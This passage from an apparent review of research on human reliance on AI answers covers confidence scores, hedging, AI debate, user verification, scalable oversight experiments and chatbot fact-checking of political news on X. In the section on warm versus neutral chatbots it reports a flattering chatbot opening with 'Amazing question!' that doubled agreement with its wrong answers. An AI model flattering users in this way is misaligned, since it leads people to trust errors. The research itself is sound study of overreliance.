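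Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about such figures. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Low figures can be especially confusing. In the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, one verdict was "False" with 31% certainty, which a reader could reasonably take to mean the claim was probably true.

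In a follow-up experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues, 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence of 85% or 30%, others with a "high" or "low" label, and others with source icons and more or less confident wording. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small gap for such different levels of confidence. How the confidence was shown made no significant difference. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount, so people had little idea whether the answer they saw was correct. However, they were only rating a screenshot, and people might respond more strongly if they had to act on the answer.

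More detailed scores did not solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with an LLM's answers, half of which were right. Each group saw either no uncertainty scores or scores for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. None of the scores reliably improved accuracy. Scores for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step made them search the web and open links less, perhaps because seeing a detailed diagram of the AI's uncertainty felt like checking the answer. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more.

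If an AI is 70% confident in each of ten answers and its confidence is well calibrated, about three will be wrong, but the percentage doesn't show which three. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but, for this reason, didn't improve their decisions. The percentage can help readers decide when to check an answer, but they still have to check it themselves. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers, although most said they sometimes did.

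### Doubt in words

Verbal hedges have worked better, at least in the first person. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of those three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group and impersonal for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

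The table gives the paper's estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

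Without hedges, overreliance was about 32 points (64.7% minus 33.0%). A first-person hedge cut it to about 13, which still left people worse off than those who had no AI. When the AI was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy by three points and the impersonal one by 12. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory breakdown. The main comparison is firmer. Overall accuracy was significantly higher in the first-person group (72.8%) than in the group whose AI never hedged (63.9%). The impersonal group's accuracy (67.9%) was not significantly higher than that of the group without hedges.

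When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, people in the first-person group also did better than people whose AI never hedged. Perhaps seeing the AI admit doubt on some questions made them more careful on the rest. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information, which may have given them less reason to look for a clear answer.

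Hedges seem to help partly by prompting people to search for more information. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" and doesn't search may gain less. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), so a developer who judges a chatbot by how much people use it would have a reason to remove the hedges.

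Confident wording has the opposite effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". (All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses.) *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers, averaged over several languages. It estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying that rate by how often the model is confident and wrong. If 20% of a model's confident answers were wrong, people would rely on a wrong answer in about 13% of the cases where the model was confident.

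### Doubt in the right place

Random hedges are a hard test because half of them are on correct answers. Hedging only the wrong answers should work better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people worked with an AI turn by turn, and acceptance of the AI's errors fell from 59% to 34%. The researchers could do this only because they knew which responses were wrong. When they used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of the 42 were on correct responses. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points for hedged errors and 18 points for correct responses, and neither change was significant. The experiment was small and did not involve fact-checking, but an AI fact-checker that was as confident when wrong as when right would have the same problem.

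Estimates from Kim, Liao and colleagues suggest roughly when a hedge is worth using. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by about eight points on wrong answers and lowered it by three on right ones, so it would help overall on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance based partly on this experiment, suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…", which combine the first person with a number. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

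### Two AIs arguing

Debate shows the reader a counterargument to the AI's argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on 121 claims about COVID-19, including that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 68 participants, selected from a pool of 650, were split evenly between people who held mainstream scientific views about the disease and people who were sceptical of those views.

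Each person first judged a claim and gave a confidence level. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the person could question either one. In a single-adviser session, one copy argued for a side the researchers had chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The AIs had reference sources to cite in both. At the end, the person judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

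Accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01). According to the paper's breakdown of the sessions, the adviser's average combines a rise in accuracy from about 62% to 84% when the adviser was right with a fall from about 61% to 37% when it was wrong.

A debate has no AI verdict, so its results can't be split by whether the AI was right. The 70% result with debate was far better than the result with a wrong adviser and well below the result with a right one. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, that adviser would help more than a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. A good fact-checker should be right more often than that on ordinary claims, so debate makes most sense for claims where the AI's confidence is low.

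Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

### Who gained from debate

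The paper reports that people with mainstream views benefited most from debate, which left them 15.2 points more accurate than the single adviser did. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the difference came from the adviser. When the adviser was wrong, accuracy fell from about 64% to 29% among people with mainstream views and from about 58% to 47% among sceptics. Perhaps people who generally trust scientific sources are also more willing to trust an AI that cites them. With 34 people in each group, the difference could also be partly due to who took part.

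These results are better than those from one-off contrastive explanations and from the debates shown to raters at Google DeepMind, neither of which clearly beat simpler help. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could answer each other, and participants could ask them questions. Either feature could explain the improvement. The cited sources could too, because no group received them without the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate helps people correct their judgements.

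Outside a laboratory, the main obstacle to using debate is time. A debate takes about 11 minutes per claim, roughly four times as long as reading the ten Wikipedia passages took in Si and colleagues' experiment. Few people who tag Grok under a post would sit through three rounds of argument, although a journalist deciding whether to publish a disputed claim might.

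## When people research the AI's answer themselves

Chatbot developers tell users to check what they read. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises people to "check citations, open links, and verify details before relying on responses", and its *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* tells readers to make sure that linked sources support the answer. Few people open such links. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers to do far more, researching each of an AI's answers for about 20 minutes. The freelancers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and ended up about as accurate as if they had copied the AI every time.

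### Sixteen hours of research

The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that searching for the text would not bring up the answer.

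For each question, participants first gave the probability that each option was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and adjusted their probabilities. After that, they researched the question online without a chatbot and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), and participants knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

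Half the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One task was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* because *krixa* meant "scream", and its guidance suggested looking up both words first. An online dictionary can quickly show what they mean, but the law and surgery questions described whole cases, which are harder to look up.

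People with the guidance chose the right option 73% of the time, and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, but the groups did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers, which would have given them a score of 75%.

Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% and 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and no longer required people to use the full 20 minutes. The second wave was small and differed in several ways, so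 it's hard to tell why.

### Why people became more confident in wrong answers

On average, the research moved people towards the truth. Those without guidance typically gave the correct option a probability of about 53% at the start, 63% after reading GPT-4's answer and 79% after the research. (These figures are converted from the paper's log-odds averages.) But people became more confident in GPT-4's answer during the research whether that answer was right or wrong. Because GPT-4 was right three times out of four, this increase in confidence alone would have improved the average.

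People moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones (p < 0.001). The paper's estimates imply that someone without guidance who started at 50% would have ended about 88% confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. So people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not nearly enough to judge them reliably.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants' written reasons suggest how it happened. One, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another saw no reasoning that pointed to the other option. A third worked through the guidance to see whether the findings fitted the AI's answer, and they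 did.

Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an AI's answer only if the research would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a reader is 75% confident in an AI's answer, and her research never contradicts a correct answer but would expose four out of five wrong ones. If she finds no contradiction, she can be about 94% confident. If her research would expose only one out of five wrong answers, she should be only about 79% confident. A non-expert spending 20 minutes on evidence law is probably closer to the second case. The participant who found nothing to dispute the AI wrote that the answer could have been "100% A".

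Not everyone who followed a wrong answer was showing confirmation bias. One participant couldn't work out a legal question and went with the AI because it was usually right, which is sensible when one doesn't understand the question. The experiment also can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from seeing the AI's answer first, because every participant saw that answer before doing any research. Some of the wrong options may have had plausible support online, and people might have believed them even without the AI.

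In an extra group described in Recchia and colleagues' extended paper, ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and with only ten people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. However, scores in the main experiment were much closer together, as one would expect if most people usually followed the same AI. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped people who were worse at research and held back those who were better.

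The questions were hard for people without training, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker where checking is easier. Many news claims are easier to check than a point of evidence law, since a reader can often find a report of the event. But the result is still worrying for claims that need expert knowledge, which are also the ones people have most reason to ask an AI about.

### Doing better than copying the AI

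Comparing people's accuracy with and without an AI's help can make the help look better than it is. When people questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' earlier experiment, their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But the model's own answers were 75% correct, so people would have done better by copying them (p = 0.007).

On two-option questions, a person does better than she would by copying the AI only if the wrong answers she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. Suppose she rejects one in ten of its right answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, this lowers her accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and she has to correct 30% of its errors to break even. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she loses nine points and has to correct 90% of its errors. As AI improves, people therefore have to become much more selective about when they overrule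 it.

One well-known experiment did find that people using an AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-option questions while chatting with an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test, and were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to skim.

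| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants described cross-examining the assistant. For example, they asked it for separate facts before asking about the whole question, or restarted the conversation and put each option to it as true or false. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that this checking may not explain the correct answers to the exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent the assistant fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6, p = 0.013), and accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. People who restarted the conversation were also less often right. The same patterns appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

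Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. On four-option questions, a person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%. If she instead copied the AI on the questions she didn't know, and it was right on 57% of them (its accuracy when simply asked for an answer), she would score about 76% without checking anything. Bowman and colleagues found almost exactly that score. This rough estimate is on the high side, because an AI will probably do worse on questions that people find hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know.

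The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination could have helped even though it went along with lower accuracy. But the reanalysis does show that a team can be more accurate than either member alone without anyone spotting a bad argument. In that case, the advantage would depend on people having knowledge that the AI lacks, and would shrink as AI systems gain that knowledge. The advantage disappeared when Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

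The strategy can't explain the results on the story questions, because nobody had time to read the story. Conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy on those questions. Participants said they had asked the assistant for quotations or distinctive words and then searched the story for them. They could really check the answers this way because the text that settled each question was on the screen.

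Both sets of results come from small groups. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task, then left out the best scorer in each group because that person had beaten the AI without help. The remaining participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the AI.

### Checking a warm or neutral chatbot

Outside a laboratory, people can decide whether and how to check an AI's answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 had already answered three of the questions correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a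 button for web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people (87%) questioned the chatbot or visited another page at least once, though questioning the same chatbot is a weak check. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people visited a website (p = 0.92), even though checking matters most when it is wrong.

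Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, either overall (p = 0.66) or when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.59). The visits may still have helped, since people may have searched more when they were unsure. But Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching online for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

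Search pages now often contain AI answers too. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment on health topics such as melatonin, found that people were less likely to answer correctly with an AI overview than with an ordinary list of links. An AI assistant alongside the search made no significant difference.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate (p = 0.008), and they suggest this as a way to check answers. The evidence for that advice is weak. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more than their own average, which suggests that the difference lay in the people rather than in the extra checks. Using other AI tools was also significantly linked to accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI may therefore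 reduce underreliance by reassuring people about correct answers, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it helps them catch wrong ones.

The chatbot's manner had a smaller and less certain effect. For about half the participants, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high with this warm version as with the neutral one (p = 0.03). But warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. One reason could be that each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Only seven people mentioned its warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them gave it as a reason for distrust.

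The six questions were unusually hard to check because the researchers had chosen ones on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, which country first recognised internet access as a basic human right depended on whether Estonia's law of 2000 counted. Many people also dropped out when asked to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. Because everyone had the chatbot and could search, the experiment can't show how much either changed people's accuracy.

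## Chatbots with web search on political news

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A study by He and colleagues tested two of these chatbots on political headlines. Both were usually right, and people's trust in the headlines mostly moved in the right direction. But when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in that headline fell about as much as trust rose after a correct verdict. Another experiment, using fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, also found that people's beliefs became more accurate on average. The accuracy of these systems depends a good deal on whether a human fact-checker has already checked the claim.

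### How the headline experiments worked

He and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 American adults from Prolific, 412 in the first and 293 in the second. Each person rated eight political headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. They had to ask at least one question and could ask as many as they liked.

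Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web as they answered. The left-leaning one was instructed to reflect left-wing principles and could use only outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones. The right-leaning one had equivalent instructions and outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible. In the first experiment, participants used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, they saw examples of each chatbot's sources, then chose one chatbot to use for all eight headlines.

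The 132 headlines came from the previous six months, and half were true. All the false headlines and about 38% of the true ones came from fact-checking organisations, and the rest came from Reuters and the Associated Press.

The left-leaning chatbot correctly judged 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, depending on the experiment. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate, at 80–86% for true headlines and 85–91% for false ones. The two chatbots had different sources and different instructions, so either could explain the gap.

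These headlines were probably easier to check than many of the posts people ask about. Fact-checkers had already written about every false one, and the chatbots were instructed to look for fact-checks, so they could often find the answer instead of working it out. A post from an hour ago is harder to check because there may be no fact-check to find.

### How trust changed

The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

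| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Because most verdicts were correct, the overall effect was good. When the first experiment's figures are weighted by roughly how often each verdict occurred, the gap between trust in true headlines and trust in false ones widened by about 1.4 points, a large improvement on a scale that spans only four points.

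People resisted wrong verdicts better when the headline was false. Calling a false headline true raised trust in it by much less than calling it false lowered trust. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust by almost as much as a correct one raised it.

These averages also give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to improve on people's first ratings. Suppose a chatbot says only "true" or "false" and is equally accurate on both kinds of headline. At the first experiment's rates, it would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines if it was right more than about 45% of the time. Both chatbots were far above that. But the calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a much less accurate chatbot. A wider gap in trust also doesn't convert neatly into more accurate judgments, because someone who moves from trusting a headline somewhat to trusting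 it completely gains a point without changing her mind about whether it is true.

The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than those for correct ones because wrong verdicts were much rarer. The paper's test statistics imply that each wrong-verdict average in the first experiment comes from about 130 to 140 ratings, and those in the second from about 50 ratings of true headlines and 80 of false ones. The rise in trust after a wrong "true" verdict was only just significant in the second experiment (p = 0.047). The falls after a wrong "false" verdict are much better supported (p < 0.0001 in both experiments).

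"Unverifiable" verdicts were probably rarer still, which may be why trust in true headlines fell after them in one experiment and rose slightly in the other. Three of the four average changes in trust were negative, so people seem to have read the label as a reason for doubt, which is useful when a headline is false but harmful when it is true. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT's unsure replies carried no such label and raised belief in two false headlines.

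### What a control group would add

Nobody in either experiment rated the headlines a second time without AI, so some of the changes in the table could have happened without a chatbot. People sometimes change their ratings because they have thought about a headline for longer or can guess what the researchers expect. Extreme first ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people answer again.

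Second thoughts alone can't account for most of the effect. Trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when the chatbots judged them true and fell by 0.96 when they judged them false, a gap of almost two points. The chatbots' mistakes were not random, so the headlines they got wrong may have differed from the rest, for instance by having less news coverage, but that alone seems unlikely to have made people lose so much trust in them. The missing group matters more for the smaller changes, such as those after "unverifiable" verdicts.

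A comparison group that searched the web unaided for the same length of time would have been even more useful, because the experiments can't show whether people would have done as well with a search engine. Participants also read a verdict, an explanation and quoted or linked sources together, so the experiments can't show which of these changed their minds.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, examined 1.67 million fact-checking requests that people made to Grok and Perplexity on a real platform, mostly about politics, economics and current events. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. For 13.6% of the posts they both rated, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. Their other disagreements were milder. If each claim that one called true and the other false has a definite answer,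 one bot was wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8%.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with Grok 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity 57.7% of the time, significantly less often than they agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API did better, agreeing with the fact-checkers at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The later version of the preprint also found almost no gap for one version of Grok on 188 posts. People who tag the bot under a post may therefore get worse answers than the underlying model can give.

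The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they had committed to their analysis in advance. Among 1,592 Americans, seeing the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. For scale, Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by almost 28%.

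This result agrees with those of He and colleagues. The study also better reflected what people see on X, because its fact-checks came from bots that anyone on the platform could tag. The average could still hide cases like those He and colleagues found, where wrong verdicts made people worse at judging claims.

### When the AI's answer is the only check

X has its own fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes about posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Wack and Warren looked for notes on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. Of these posts, 84.4% had no note and only 3.3% had one on display. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answers within about a minute.

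Without Grok, most of these posts would have had no fact-check. An average gain in accuracy is therefore more valuable than it would be if AI were replacing careful human work. But for the same reason, when Grok is wrong, readers will rarely find a correction beside its answer.

The gap is widest for accurate posts. X's rules don't let it display notes that confirm a post, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes about posts in this sample. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations either. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a database of 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". An AI that answers whatever people ask can confirm accurate news far more often, and in He and colleagues' experiments a correct "true" improved trust judgements more than any other verdict. A wrong "false" worsened them by about as much, so an inaccurate assistant could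 also do most harm when people ask about accurate news.

According to Glauser, an early version of Renault and colleagues' preprint found that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Not all such disagreements are errors by the bots. In Wack and Warren's data, 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true concerned framing, missing context or minor details rather than the main claim. One-word verdicts work badly for posts that are literally true but misleading.

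Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict participation in Community Notes had Grok not launched. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the predictions. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and other changes on X could have contributed. If the decline is real, it could eventually make Grok's answers worse too, because chatbots that search the web do best when they can find a person's fact-check.

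AI can also write Community Notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes a system that researches a post on the web and on X, decides whether it needs a note, drafts one, checks the links and submits it. The paper reports that volunteers found the system's notes broadly helpful. Indicator reports that automated writers produced about 18% of all helpful notes in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. People judge the AI's notes before other readers see them, which should stop some mistakes but makes the process slower than asking Grok, which is popular for its speed.

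### How accurate AI fact-checkers are now

The chatbots that He and colleagues tested were right about 80% to 91% of the time on recent political headlines, most of which were easy to look up. No single figure covers all claims, because accuracy depends on the model, the subject and what the model can find.

DeVerna and colleagues' 2025 test of 15 models measured how much the available sources matter. The claims came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". This is much harder than choosing between true and false, because a model that chooses "Mostly true" when PolitiFact chose "Half true" gets no credit.

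The researchers scored each model by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model was right when it used the label) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that received it). Macro F1 is the average of the six labels' F1 scores, so a model can't score well by using only the most common labels.

Without sources, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's score by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

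The models did best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles, with GPT-4o scoring 0.90. For each claim, a program picked the most similar summaries from a collection of about 24,000. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the program picked six, the right article was among them 98% of the time. The test therefore shows that models can recognise and repeat a professional's verdict, which is useful for a rumour that keeps coming back, but it doesn't show how well they would judge a claim that nobody had checked.

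Web search gave models some of the same advantage as the supplied summaries. Without those summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best systems of late 2026 perform. Those newer systems probably still depend on good sources.

Newer tests show large differences between models. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) put questions about voting in US elections to six chatbots. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four, including Grok 4.3 at 66%, scored between 61% and 66%. Across all six, 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave the wrong election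 date. Answering questions about how to vote is different from checking claims, but both require a chatbot to find current information and report it correctly.

Chatbots also did fairly well with foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which is a concern because people see them without choosing to consult an AI.

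Very recent claims remain difficult for chatbots. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles on them. After it published one on a claim involving AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

Another claim was that Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly said that he hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped that error but made a new one. Grok would have passed a test that counts only correct verdicts both times, even though a reader would have come away with a false belief. Such a test can therefore make an assistant look more reliable than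 it is.

Wars produce new claims and many fake pictures, and they are when people have the least chance of checking a chatbot's answers themselves. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inconsistent answers about wartime posts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that in another war involving Iran, Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material and sometimes identified it correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Neither report gives a general error rate.

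### How politics affects people's responses

In He and colleagues' experiments, it mattered surprisingly little whether a fact-checking chatbot shared the reader's politics. Correct verdicts changed trust in the right direction either way, and for false headlines there was no clear difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

For true headlines that clashed with a reader's views, the gain in trust was slightly smaller when the reader saw the chatbot as politically distant. He and colleagues measured political distance on a seven-point scale. For a headline four points from the reader's own position, their estimates imply that each extra point of distance from the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. For headlines close to the reader's views, they imply a slight increase instead. Participants rated the chatbots' politics at the end, so some may have called a chatbot distant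 because they disliked its verdicts.

The paper also reports that in the second experiment, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the reader's politics. But its coefficient for political distance (0.157) has the opposite sign, so the direction of this effect is unclear.

Politics had more influence on which chatbot people chose. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was a little less accurate. Renault and colleagues found a similar split on X, where people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

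An AI's reputation seems to matter more than the slant of its answers. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no well-known name. When Renault and colleagues told people that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Politicians who attack an AI as biased could therefore weaken its corrections, even if its answers don't change.

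Experiments comparing AI fact-check labels with human ones have produced conflicting results for conservatives. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments, forthcoming in *MIS Quarterly*, with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source.

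In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%.

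The two sets of results may be more compatible than they seem. The MIS Quarterly experiments found their clearest differences in belief, while Hegemann measured engagement, and people can share a post they don't believe or ignore one they do. Attitudes may also have changed as more people started using AI. The MIS Quarterly experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, and Hegemann cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

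## Judging news alone after a month of AI help

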